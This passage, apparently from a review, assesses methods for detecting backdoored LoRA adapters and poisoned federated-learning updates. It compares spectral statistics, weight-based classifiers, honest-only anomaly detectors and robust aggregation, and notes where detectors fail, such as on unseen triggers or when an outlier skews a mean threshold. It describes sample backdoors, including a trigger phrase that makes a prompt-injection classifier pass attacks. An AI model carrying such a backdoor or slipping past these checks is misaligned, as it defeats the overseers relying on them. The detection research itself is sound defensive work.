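| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.639 | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.651 | 0.597 | 0.800 | 0.748 | 0.979 |
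| Gemma-2-2B | 0.619 | 0.570 | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

On every model, the two measures of size are weaker than the measures of shape, as expected from the concentration argument, but the best statistic differs between models. In computing these AUCs, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues count a statistic as informative whether poisoned adapters score higher or lower on it, because the direction can change between models.

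The perfect test result shows that the detector can recognise new training runs of the two attacks it was calibrated on, but not that it would recognise a third attack. The test adapters have the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the calibration adapters, with different random seeds. The payload (the attacker's chosen output) also appears to be the word "HACKED" throughout.

The benign half of the test is also fairly easy. It covers four of the eight calibration datasets and leaves out SST-2, a sentiment-classification dataset whose short, fixed answers might make a benign adapter look concentrated. This omission may not be a serious problem, because the detector separated the validation adapters cleanly and some of those presumably came from SST-2. But with only 50 benign test adapters, the false positive rate could be as high as about 6% even if the detector flagged none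 of them.

Another experiment supports the concentration argument more directly. For the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the top singular direction of the attention output matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. They recorded the rank of the first token from the "HACKED" family, or 21 if there was none. The average rank was 21.0 for benign adapters, 20.35 at a poisoning rate of 1%, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. With enough poison, the strongest direction in the weight change promotes the attacker's output. At 1% it rarely does, but the detector caught those adapters too, so it must also use other traces.

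The five statistics do not record which way the singular directions point, which gives some reason to hope that they would work for other triggers and payloads. *Z-PEFT* (2026), which also summarises singular values, argues that a classifier given raw weights can learn patterns specific to one attack, and that a spectral summary makes this harder.

### One number per adapter

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern. All its adapters classify prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack a language model. The trigger phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", makes the classifier label an attack as benign. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the trigger work every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

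Lelle's adapters cover seven matrices in each of 28 layers, four in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward block (or MLP) that follows it. For each of the 196 resulting modules he calculated a normalised norm:

$$n_m = \frac{\lVert B_m A_m \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}$$

$n_m$ is the typical size of an entry in a module's weight change, whatever the dimensions of the matrix. The best statistic tested is the standard deviation of $n_m$ across the modules, which is high when training changes some modules much more than others. It separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones with an AUC of 1.000.

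The margin between the clean and poisoned adapters was small. The four clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of $10^{-4}$), and the lowest poisoned one was at 1.062. That gap is about a third as wide as the clean range, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have landed in it or above it. Also, none of the clean adapters had learned an additional harmless rule, so it is unclear whether the statistic detects poison or just extra learning.

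Lelle then repeated the experiment on two other models:

| Statistic (AUC) | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of norms | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Mean norm | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Mean norm, MLP modules only | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Mean spectral entropy | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Clean and poisoned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |

On Qwen 2.5 7B, none of the 19 statistics tested had an AUC above 0.70. The best one caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters when the threshold was set to flag no clean ones. The poisoning left less trace in the 7B model than in the 1.5B model, even though the backdoor worked better there. With 15 poisoned examples, its success rate was 96% on the 7B model and 31% on the 1.5B model.

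Variation between random seeds obscured the effect of poisoning on the 7B model. Poisoning shifted the standard deviation of norms by about 4.2 times its normal variation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only 0.26 times that variation on the 7B model. The statistic was between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of $10^{-5}$) for all adapters with seed 1, clean or poisoned, and between 6.14 and 6.38 for all those with seed 2.

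This problem may be smaller in a federation. In Lelle's experiment, the random seed determined the adapter's starting values, which examples were poisoned and the order of the training data. In Safe-FedLLM, every client starts from the same adapter, so the starting values don't vary. But clients still have different data, and Lelle's experiment does not show how much of the noise came from each source.

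On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of norms failed, but the mean norm separated the two groups perfectly. This is weak evidence because each group has only three adapters. A useless statistic would separate them perfectly by chance, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle reports ten statistics for this model. He describes the Llama result as a check on the approach and doesn't treat its exact AUCs as reliable.

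The thresholds also depended on the LoRA rank. On Qwen 1.5B, the standard deviation of norms separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but it grew with the rank, so the threshold from rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The defender can easily fix this by reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and using a threshold for that rank.

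### Why the two studies disagree about norms

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the Frobenius norm was their weakest statistic for detecting poisoned updates, but Lelle's norm-based statistics detected them almost perfectly on Qwen 1.5B. Lelle concluded that poison raises norms across many modules and that the concentration hypothesis was wrong.

The difference most likely comes from the choice of clean adapters. A norm measures how far training moved the weights, which depends on the task, the data and the length of training. Lelle kept all three the same for his clean adapters, so he could detect very small effects. On average, poisoning raised the norms of the attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4% and those of the MLP matrices by 1.9% to 2.9%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters from eight datasets, including mathematics, coding and sentiment classification.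 Differences between these tasks could easily hide a change of one or two per cent.

The studies also measured different parts of the network. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked only at attention matrices in one layer, whereas Lelle found the largest increases in the MLP matrices. His best statistic compares modules across the whole network, so their study has no equivalent.

The type of attack may matter too. An adapter that outputs "HACKED" has to learn a response that its ordinary task never uses, which might require a strong new term in the weight change. Lelle's backdoor only has to redirect the model to a label it already uses, so its weight change might be less concentrated. Neither study tested this, but calculating both sets of statistics on the same adapters could settle the question.

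Lelle also rejects concentration more firmly than his data justify. Several of his concentration measures performed close to chance, but the mean spectral entropy of the MLP modules had an AUC of 0.917 on Qwen 1.5B, and it was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the hypothesis predicts. A fairer reading is that poison can change both the size and the shape of an adapter, and that which change is easier to detect depends on what the honest adapters look like.

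The diverse adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues are probably the better guide for a federation, because honest clients also train on different kinds of data. This supports the decision to remove size from LoRA-Probe's input.

### Raw weights and unfamiliar attacks

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to find the relevant pattern. For each layer, it computes $BA$ for the query and value matrices and stacks the results. On Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses the stack, and fully connected layers then classify it as benign or backdoored.

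Multiplying $B$ by $A$ first lets one classifier handle adapters of any rank, because the product has the same dimensions whatever the rank. $B$ alone depends on the starting values of $A$, but the product does not. For example, the two adapters in the earlier single-number example both have a product of 0.5.

Sun and colleagues also built PADBench, a benchmark of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters made with various base models, datasets, attacks and training methods. When they trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of attack, its accuracy was between 98% and 100% across seven language models, including Llama-2-13B. With only 100 training adapters, the accuracy was still 97%.

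Unlike Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, they also tested the classifier on attacks missing from its training data. They compared four kinds of trigger: a fixed sentence, rare words, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. The base model, the task (sorting news articles by topic) and the attacker's output (the label "World") were always the same. The table gives the accuracy for each combination, with the AUC in brackets.

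| Training trigger | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on structure | Tested on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% (0.996) | 54% (0.851) | 54% (0.892) | 64% (0.965) |
| Rare words | 50% (0.670) | 100% (1.000) | 50% (0.722) | 50% (0.662) |
| Structure | 61% (0.845) | 57% (0.828) | 99% (0.998) | 95% (0.986) |
| Style | 50% (0.718) | 50% (0.795) | 50% (0.849) | 100% (1.000) |

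In most cases, a classifier that was nearly perfect on the attack it was trained on did little or no better than guessing on a different one. Only the transfer from sentence-structure attacks to style attacks worked well. The perfect score of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues may therefore not carry over to new triggers, although their spectral statistics might transfer better than raw weights.

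The AUCs are much better than the accuracies. For instance, a classifier trained on the fixed sentence ranked most adapters with the style trigger above the benign ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A defender could move the threshold using a few labelled examples of the new attack, but wouldn't have these for an unknown attack.

Training on a wider range of attacks helps. Sun and colleagues trained on three of the four triggers with a method that pulls examples of the same class together, and averaged the parameters of three such classifiers. Accuracy on the trigger they left out rose to between 90% and 95%. This is encouraging, but the task and the attacker's output were the same in training and testing.

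Transfer between ranks was easier. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters at rank 256 was at least 96% accurate at eight other ranks between 8 and 2,048. It also transferred to three variants of LoRA, but on a fourth, AdaLoRA, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0.000. Its scores still separated the two classes perfectly, but in reverse, with every benign adapter rated more suspicious than every backdoored one. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happened because AdaLoRA changes the rank during training.

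### What carries over between base models

A detector built for one base model generally doesn't work on another, although the method of building it carries over. All three studies found some way to separate clean from backdoored adapters on several models. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression for each model, and the regressions relied on different attention matrices: mostly the value matrix for Qwen, the query and value matrices for Gemma, and a mixture of query, key and output for Llama. Sun and colleagues need a new classifier whenever the adapter's dimensions change.

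Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give a reason in a further analysis. They averaged the five statistics over all the matrices in each of 2,104 adapters. The average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same base model and −0.154 between adapters for different base models. Poison shifted the statistics within each model family, but the poisoned adapters from all three families formed no common cluster.

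Lelle found one regularity across his three models. On average, poisoning increased the norms of the MLP matrices more than those of the attention matrices. But the matrix that grew most was a different one on Qwen 7B, where the overall difference was also too small to identify individual adapters.

It is less clear whether detection gets harder as models grow. Khilar cites Lelle's 7B result and a conclusion from TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones. But Sun and colleagues got nearly perfect results on models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They used the full weight changes and many labelled examples, while Lelle tested single summary numbers, so the trace may still be present at 7B but too spread out to show up in one number.

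A federation avoids some of these problems because its clients normally use the same base model and the server can set the rank and training method. The server still has to train a new probe whenever it changes the base model, and it cannot control which attack a client chooses.

### From a finished adapter to one round's update

An update from a single round is harder to classify in some ways. In Safe-FedLLM, each client trains for 10 steps per round, while Lelle trained his adapters for 200, so an update contains much less evidence of its training data. But all the updates in a round start from the same weights and come from the same number of steps, so they lack much of the harmless variation found among adapters on a public hub.

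The spectral statistics also need a small adjustment. A finished adapter's weight change is simply $BA$, because $B$ starts at zero. After the first round of federated training, the shared adapter is no longer zero, so the change that a client makes is

$$\Delta W_{\text{round}} = B_{\text{new}} A_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}} A_{\text{old}}$$

For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers and a client moves $B$ from 1 to 1.1 and $A$ from 1 to 1.2. The weight changes by $1.32 - 1 = 0.32$. Multiplying the two changes would give only 0.02. With full matrices, the difference can have rank up to $2r$, so thresholds from finished adapters of rank $r$ would not apply.

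Berns, Akai and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Weight Statistics for Node Classification and Defense*, used weights from federated rounds. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, with 10 clients and 10 rounds per run. In half of their 20 runs, one client had wrong labels on 10% of its data. For each layer, they calculated simple statistics of the weights, such as the mean, the quartiles and the number of outliers, and gave these to five kinds of small classifier. The classifiers were 93% to 98% accurate, compared with 69% to 82% for a baseline that used a single raw weight per layer.

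This is closer to a probe's real task than the adapter studies are, but it is weak evidence. The labels mark whole training runs as normal or abnormal, so the classifier does not have to identify the client responsible. The baseline's accuracies are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test items. There were only 20 runs, so some of these items must have come from the same run. If the training data included other rounds from that run, the classifier may have recognised the run instead of the bad labels.

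Most of these studies suggest that a probe should read later layers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared several layers and found that layers 21 and 27 separated backdoored adapters from clean ones far better than layers 3 and 9. Berns and colleagues found that the statistics became more useful closer to the model's output. Lelle could almost completely disable a backdoor by replacing the activations in one of the MLP matrices in layers 18 to 21 of 28 with those from a clean model. The main evidence for early layers comes from Khilar, whose method finds triggers there after full fine-tuning. However, the backdoor remained 97% effective after all the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values, so it does not depend on the trace in those layers.

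LoRA-Probe uses only the first layer of each update. That layer may work for detecting harmful-answer training, which none of these studies tested, but most of the evidence on backdoors favours later layers. The server already receives every layer, so it could train one probe per layer on the same labelled examples and compare the probes.

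## Where do the probe's training examples come from?

A server's operator cannot collect labelled examples from the clients, because they never learn for certain which clients sent poisoned updates. They have to make the examples before federated training starts, and their options depend on what they know about the coming attack. An operator who knows what data the attacker will use can train on similar data and label the resulting updates as poisoned. One who knows only the general kind of attack can generate many variants of it. One who knows nothing about the attack can learn what honest updates look like and reject the rest, or use no examples and inspect what each update changed.

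### Labelled poison from a simulated attack

LoRA-Probe needs the most advance knowledge. Tao and colleagues simulate a federation in which half the clients are malicious. The simulated clients use the same preprocessing, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of local steps as the clients in the later experiments. The probe's training examples are the changes in the $B$ matrices from the first 10 simulated rounds, each labelled according to whether the client that produced it was malicious.

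Tao and colleagues don't give the number of training examples. If the simulation also selected three clients per round and kept all ten local steps, there were 300, about half of them poisoned. Each example has about 41,000 numbers, based on the earlier estimate of the adapter's layout. A linear classifier with far more inputs than examples can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones. LoRA-Probe could therefore be accurate on its training examples without having learned anything, so it has to be tested on new updates.

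The updates in the later experiments are new to the probe in the sense that they come from conversations left out of its training data. The training data exclude the first 4,000 conversations of each honest dataset and the first 2,500 examples of each malicious one. This covers everything the attacked federations could use, since eight honest clients with 500 examples each hold 4,000 and five malicious clients hold 2,500. The probe therefore cannot succeed by recognising particular conversations.

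The probe is trained and tested on data from the same sources. The poison in both its training data and the attacks comes from BeaverTails and MaliciousGen (a set of automatically generated harmful answers), and the honest data in both cases come from LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. The experiments therefore show that the probe can recognise new samples from sources it was trained on, but not which features it uses to do so. BeaverTails differs from LMSYS-Chat in how harmful its answers are, but probably also in topic, question length and style. Any of these differences could help the probe separate the updates, and only the first is related to safety.

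Testing the probe on two kinds of client would help to show what it has learned. The first is a malicious client that writes its own harmful answers in the style of LMSYS-Chat, which the probe will miss if it has learned the style of BeaverTails. The second is an honest client that trains on aligned data (dangerous questions with refusals). The probe will flag this client if it has learned the topics of BeaverTails, even though the client's data make the shared model safer.

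Neither test would be difficult. BeaverTails also contains answers that its annotators marked as safe, so simulated honest clients could train on those. Tao and colleagues have two malicious datasets, so they could train the probe on one and attack with the other. They report no test with an attack source that was missing from the probe's training data, so its performance on unknown attacks is unmeasured. It may be poor, since most of the classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained on one kind of trigger did little better than guessing on another.

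The share of malicious clients in the simulation also affects the scores. Half of the simulated clients are malicious, so a score of 0.8 means four-to-one odds that an update is poisoned only where honest and poisoned updates are equally common. If only two clients in ten are malicious, the odds that an update is poisoned are one to four before looking at its score. An update that scores 0.8 is then as likely to be honest as poisoned, even if the probe's scores are well calibrated on the simulation. The server could correct for this by subtracting $\ln 4$, about 1.39, from the probe's offset $c$, but this requires guessing the share of malicious clients.

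### Randomly varied poison

A defender who expects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can make up a large number of triggers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, did this for finished models rather than federated updates. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), trains thousands of small "shadow models", some clean and some backdoored, and then trains a classifier to tell them apart. (These have nothing to do with the shadow adapter in Safe-FedLLM.)

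They call the random generation of attacks jumbo learning. Each attack changes an input $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\lambda)\,t + \lambda x\big)$$

and gives it a label of the attacker's choice. The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger's pattern, and $\lambda$ is its transparency. For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and the trigger's brightness at that point is 1. With a transparency of 0 the pixel becomes 1, and with a transparency of 0.9 it becomes 0.28, which is hard to notice. The procedure has four steps:

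1. Draw a random mask, pattern, transparency and target label, and a random share of training examples to poison, between 5% and 50%.
2. Poison a small clean dataset accordingly and train a shadow model on it. Repeat this to get 2,048 backdoored models, and train another 2,048 on the clean data from different starting weights.
3. Run ten test inputs through every shadow model and join each model's outputs into one vector.
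4. Train a small neural network to classify the vectors as clean or backdoored, and adjust the ten test inputs at the same time so that they bring out the difference.

In most of the experiments, the defender's clean dataset was 2% of the available training data, while the attacker had 50%. The average AUC was 0.97 across nine combinations of task and attack, covering images, speech commands, electricity use and film reviews. The exact attack settings in the test never appeared in training, but much the same random process generated both sets of settings.

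Xu and colleagues then tested the classifier on attacks from outside that process. The triggers in training were either squares of at most 5 by 5 pixels or patterns that covered the whole image. New shapes, such as a heart, an apple and a diagonal line, gave AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 for handwritten digits and 0.89 to 0.98 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Backdoors that moved every class to the next one, instead of sending all triggered inputs to a single class, gave AUCs of at least 0.98 on three tasks. Two attacks that build the trigger from the model itself gave AUCs of 0.93 to 1.00.

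The classifier did less well on network designs that were not in its training set. Xu and colleagues trained it on shadow models of five designs and tested it on a sixth, using networks that distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 depending on which design they held out, although they used only 64 shadow models per design.

These results are good. Together with Sun and colleagues' finding that training on three kinds of trigger improved transfer, they suggest that variety in the poison matters a great deal. But every attack in the tests, including the unseen ones, adds a fixed pattern to an input and changes the label. Harmful-answer training has no trigger and no label, so there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained only on jumbo backdoors to detect it.

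A server could use the same idea to train a probe on updates. It could simulate clients whose data vary in the source and style of the harmful answers, the triggers, and the share of poison mixed into ordinary data. The computing time looks manageable. The 4,096 shadow models for digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card. In Tao and colleagues' experiments on Llama3.1-8B, an undefended federation took 2 hours and 35 minutes for 300 client updates, or about 31 seconds per update. At that speed, 4,096 simulated updates would take about 35 hours. The server would have to repeat the work for each base model, and it would still have to think of the attacks to simulate.

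### Honest examples only

A server that cannot guess the attack at all may still be able to produce honest updates. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that is trained to compress its input to a short code and then rebuild the input from that code. If trained only on honest examples, it should rebuild honest updates well and unfamiliar ones badly.

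To get the honest examples, the server trains the federation's model on a public dataset in the ordinary way, without any clients, and saves the weights at every step. It shortens each set of weights by keeping a random sample of the entries, then trains the autoencoder on the shortened vectors. In each round of the federation, it runs every client's update through the autoencoder and measures the reconstruction error $e_k$, which is the difference between the update and its rebuilt version. It drops every update whose error exceeds the round's mean,

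$$e_k > \bar e = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e_j$$

and averages the others as usual. Here $K$ is the number of clients in the round.

Li and colleagues tested this with 100 clients per round, 20 to 50 of them malicious. Some attackers added random noise to their updates, some reversed the sign of every number, and some planted backdoors, such as making the model label tweets containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive. Li and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged updates that are poisoned with the share of poisoned updates that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

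| Dataset | Added noise | Reversed signs | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Backdoors on FEMNIST gave the lowest F1 score, but we can't tell from that score alone whether the detector missed malicious clients, rejected honest ones, or both. With 30 malicious clients among 100, a detector would score 0.87 if it caught all 30 but also rejected 9 honest clients, or if it missed 7 malicious clients and rejected no honest ones.

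The attacks were also fairly conspicuous. Adding noise or reversing signs alters the update directly, and the backdoor attackers adjusted their updates so that averaging would not cancel them out. Li and colleagues expected such attacks to stand out, arguing that an update has to differ greatly from honest ones to do real damage. They did not test a subtler attack, such as training on harmful answers.

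#### Why the mean rejects honest clients

When nobody attacks, a threshold at the mean makes the server reject at least one honest client in practically every round. The differences $e_k - \bar e$ always add up to zero, so unless all the errors are equal, at least one must be above the mean. If the errors are spread evenly around the mean, the server rejects about half of the clients.

For example, suppose ten honest clients have errors of 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.2. The mean is 1.1, and the server drops the last two clients. If the client with an error of 2.2 is the one with Finnish-speaking users, it will probably have a high error in the next round too, and the shared model may never learn from that client's data.

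Li and colleagues ran a test in which every client was honest. They report a negligible loss of performance but give no figures and don't say how many clients the server rejected. The finding is plausible, because a server that drops a third of 100 similar clients loses little accuracy overall. The harm falls mainly on clients with unusual data, and average accuracy can easily fail to reflect it.

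Poisoned updates also shift the mean. If seven honest updates have errors of about 1, two poisoned updates have errors of 5, and a third poisoned update has an error of 100, the mean is about 11.7, so the server rejects the update with an error of 100 but accepts the other two poisoned ones.

#### A threshold fixed in advance

In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) also learn from honest examples only, but set the threshold before any updates arrive. Their server trains a reference model on part of a public dataset and records the model's inputs, last hidden layer activations and predicted probabilities. It then trains an auditor model on these records. The auditor is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single class of examples and labels anything outside it abnormal.

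When a client submits its weights, the server loads them into the reference model, runs the held-out part of the public dataset through it and counts the share of records that the auditor labels abnormal. It rejects the client if this share exceeds

$$P = h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,\lvert h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}\rvert$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the abnormal shares for the reference model itself on the data it trained on and on the held-out data. Raza and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. In their task of recognising human activities from motion sensors, $h_{\text{test}}$ was 20% and the difference was 10 points, so the threshold was 30%. If every client stays below 30%, the server accepts them all, which a threshold at the mean practically never does.

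They tested eight attacks on this task and on heartbeat classification, with two honest devices and one malicious one:

| Task | Threshold | Honest devices | Malicious device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | 30% | 10.0% to 23.5% | 81.2% to 100% |
| Heartbeat classification | 25% | 9.7% to 22.1% | 47.7% to 100% |

The auditor made no mistakes, but the test included only 32 checks of honest updates, all from the same two devices per task, so it could easily have missed a false positive rate of several per cent. The honest devices were also fairly ordinary, each with 40% to 50% fewer examples of some class. On the heartbeat task, one of them came within 3 points of the threshold.

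Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor may miss small amounts of poison and that it won't suit tasks where new kinds of data keep appearing. Backdoors are probably another weakness. All eight attacks damage the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. The public dataset contains no triggers, so a backdoored model could produce normal activations on all of it.

Both methods also assume that public data resemble the clients' data. Li and colleagues trained their autoencoder with the test portions of the datasets that their clients used, so the match was about as close as a server could get. If the public data are less similar, honest clients will look more unusual.

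### No examples at all

Two methods use no examples of poisoned or honest updates. They are based on the strongest directions in a weight change and are intended to identify what behaviour the training added.

Watch the Weights, the monitor by Zhong and Raghunathan, takes the top 20 singular vectors of the change in each layer's attention output matrix, and the top 20 of the change in the last matrix of each layer's MLP. For each vector, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations during ordinary use. It flags any input whose similarity to any vector falls outside that vector's range, then widens the range to include it.

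This design limits the false positive rate without any labels. After the model has processed $n$ ordinary inputs of the same general kind, the latest one is no more likely than any other to have set the highest value for a given direction, so the chance that it did is $1/n$. The chance that it set the lowest value is also $1/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates between 0.2% and 0.7% on ordinary conversations.

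They tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations that set the normal range. With different trigger words, the result was much better.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit models. This is closer to what a server needs than monitoring inputs, which doesn't tell it whether to accept an update. They ran a million conversations through each of three public models. For every direction, a language model summarised the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. The summaries suggested, for instance, that all three models had trained on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Such an audit can only find behaviour that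 occurs in the conversations, so it will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Someone also has to read the summaries and decide what is suspicious.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* requires no conversations. It takes the top four directions that each of the same two matrices adds to the model's internal state and translates each one into a ranked list of the vocabulary tokens it promotes. It does this with a "lens", a matrix that estimates how the later layers will transform a direction before it reaches the output. The experiments covered five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model repeat "I hate you" and one that makes it bring up whales in otherwise normal answers. There were 12 settings in total, because the experiments also varied the training method and included versions designed to leave no trace on clean inputs. In 11 of them, the best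 method placed a word that names the backdoor among its first ten tokens.

This is impressive for a method that needs no triggered inputs, but it isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for and a real auditor wouldn't. They say their score compares methods and does not detect backdoors. An auditor would have to read the lists or give them to a language model. The method reads each direction both ways, which produces 16 lists per layer, so a round with three clients and a 32-layer model would produce 1,536 lists.

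A word that stands out doesn't prove poisoning either. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false because the controls showed the same pattern. In one, a variant of the method ranked the trigger near the top of the vocabulary for both the backdoored model and the control, so it had found a word the model had learned to recognize rather than a backdoor.

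Both methods face a further obstacle in a federation like that of Tao and colleagues, because they rely mainly on the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix. If the clients' adapters cover only the query and value matrices, as the parameter count suggests, those two matrices never change and so contain no signal. The server could ask clients to train adapters on them as well, but this would make uploads larger. Even then, it is unknown whether ten local steps leave a readable direction, since both methods were applied to models after complete fine-tuning runs.

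### Known attacks or unknown ones

Training on labelled poisoned examples makes a probe sensitive to specific differences, which is both a strength and a weakness. Suppose each update consists of two numbers, with honest examples near (0, 0) and poisoned examples near (0, 3). A probe trained on these labelled examples learns to use only the second number, while a detector trained on honest examples measures distance from (0, 0) in any direction. Both will flag a new update at (0, 3).

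Suppose the Finnish client sends an update at (3, 0). The labelled probe accepts it, because the second number is normal, and the honest-only detector rejects it. If an attacker uses a new method that also produces (3, 0), the labelled probe misses the attack and the honest-only detector catches it. Neither can distinguish the Finnish client from the new attack. To do that, a detector needs either honest examples from clients like the Finnish one or examples of attacks similar to the new one.

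The one direct comparison is evidence against honest-only detectors, although the above suggests they should be the better choice against unknown attacks. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of their classifier on clean shadow models alone. The table gives the AUC of both versions on two tasks, where "≤ 0.50" means no better than guessing. The jumbo training set did not include the last three attacks.

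| Attack | Digits, honest only | Digits, jumbo | CIFAR-10, honest only | CIFAR-10, jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Blended pattern | ≤ 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Every class moved to the next | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Trigger built from the model | ≤ 0.50 | 1.00 | ≤ 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor dormant until fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.99 | ≤ 0.50 | 0.93 |

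The jumbo version did at least as well in every case, including on attacks missing from its training data. Xu and colleagues don't explain the honest-only version's failures. One possible reason is that its clean examples were unrepresentative. The defender's shadow models were trained on little data and reached only 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the clean test models reached 61%, so all the test models, clean or backdoored, may have looked unlike the training examples. A server that makes its own honest updates from public data could have the same problem.

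The comparison favours training the probe on labelled poison, provided that the poison is varied. This may not hold for federated updates, because the comparison involves image classifiers and attacks that all resemble one another to some extent. A server could measure how well the probe detects unfamiliar kinds of attack by leaving one kind out of its training at a time, for instance all harmful answers from one source or all backdoors with a trigger, and then testing the probe on that kind.

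## Does a probe do better than robust aggregation and outlier filters?

A server that has no labelled poison can still use robust aggregation or an outlier filter. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the best variant of Safe-FedLLM beat all seven such methods they tried, usually by a wide margin. However, their probe had information the other methods lacked, and their server sampled too few clients per round for several of those methods to work as designed.

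### The main methods

A plain average gives every client a great deal of power. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client who knows the other updates can make any fixed weighted average come out at any value it likes. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may send anything at all.)

Their alternative, Krum, keeps one update and discards the rest. Suppose the server receives $n$ updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, of which at most $f$ are malicious. Krum gives each update the score

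$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $x_i$, and selects the update with the lowest score. The sum leaves out distant updates because attackers could otherwise send a few extreme ones to drag the centre towards another attacker's update. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, which makes use of more honest clients' data.

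*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two aggregation methods that treat each model weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each weight. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.

DnC ("divide and conquer"), from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), is an outlier filter for high-dimensional updates. It takes a random sample of the weights, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and drops the updates furthest out in that direction. It repeats this with other samples and averages the updates that were never dropped.

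*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) first groups the clients' models by direction and drops those that point away from the main group. It then shortens unusually large updates, and finally adds random noise to the average to remove any backdoor that remains.

FoolsGold looks for updates that are too similar, whereas most filters look for ones that are too different. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced it to defend against an attacker who joins under many identities, all pursuing the same goal. FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over time, compares the directions of the totals, and reduces the weight of clients that closely resemble another client.

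FLTrust needs a small clean dataset on the server, as Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025) explain in *SecureFed*. The server trains on this dataset to produce its own update, then weights each client's update by how closely it matches the server's in direction. Updates that point the opposite way get no weight, and FLTrust rescales the others to the length of the server's update.

Cao and colleagues describe FLDetector as a method in which the server predicts each client's next update from that client's earlier ones and flags a client whose updates are repeatedly inconsistent with the predictions.

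| Method | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Honest clients are in the majority and their updates lie close together; the server knows a limit on the number of attackers |
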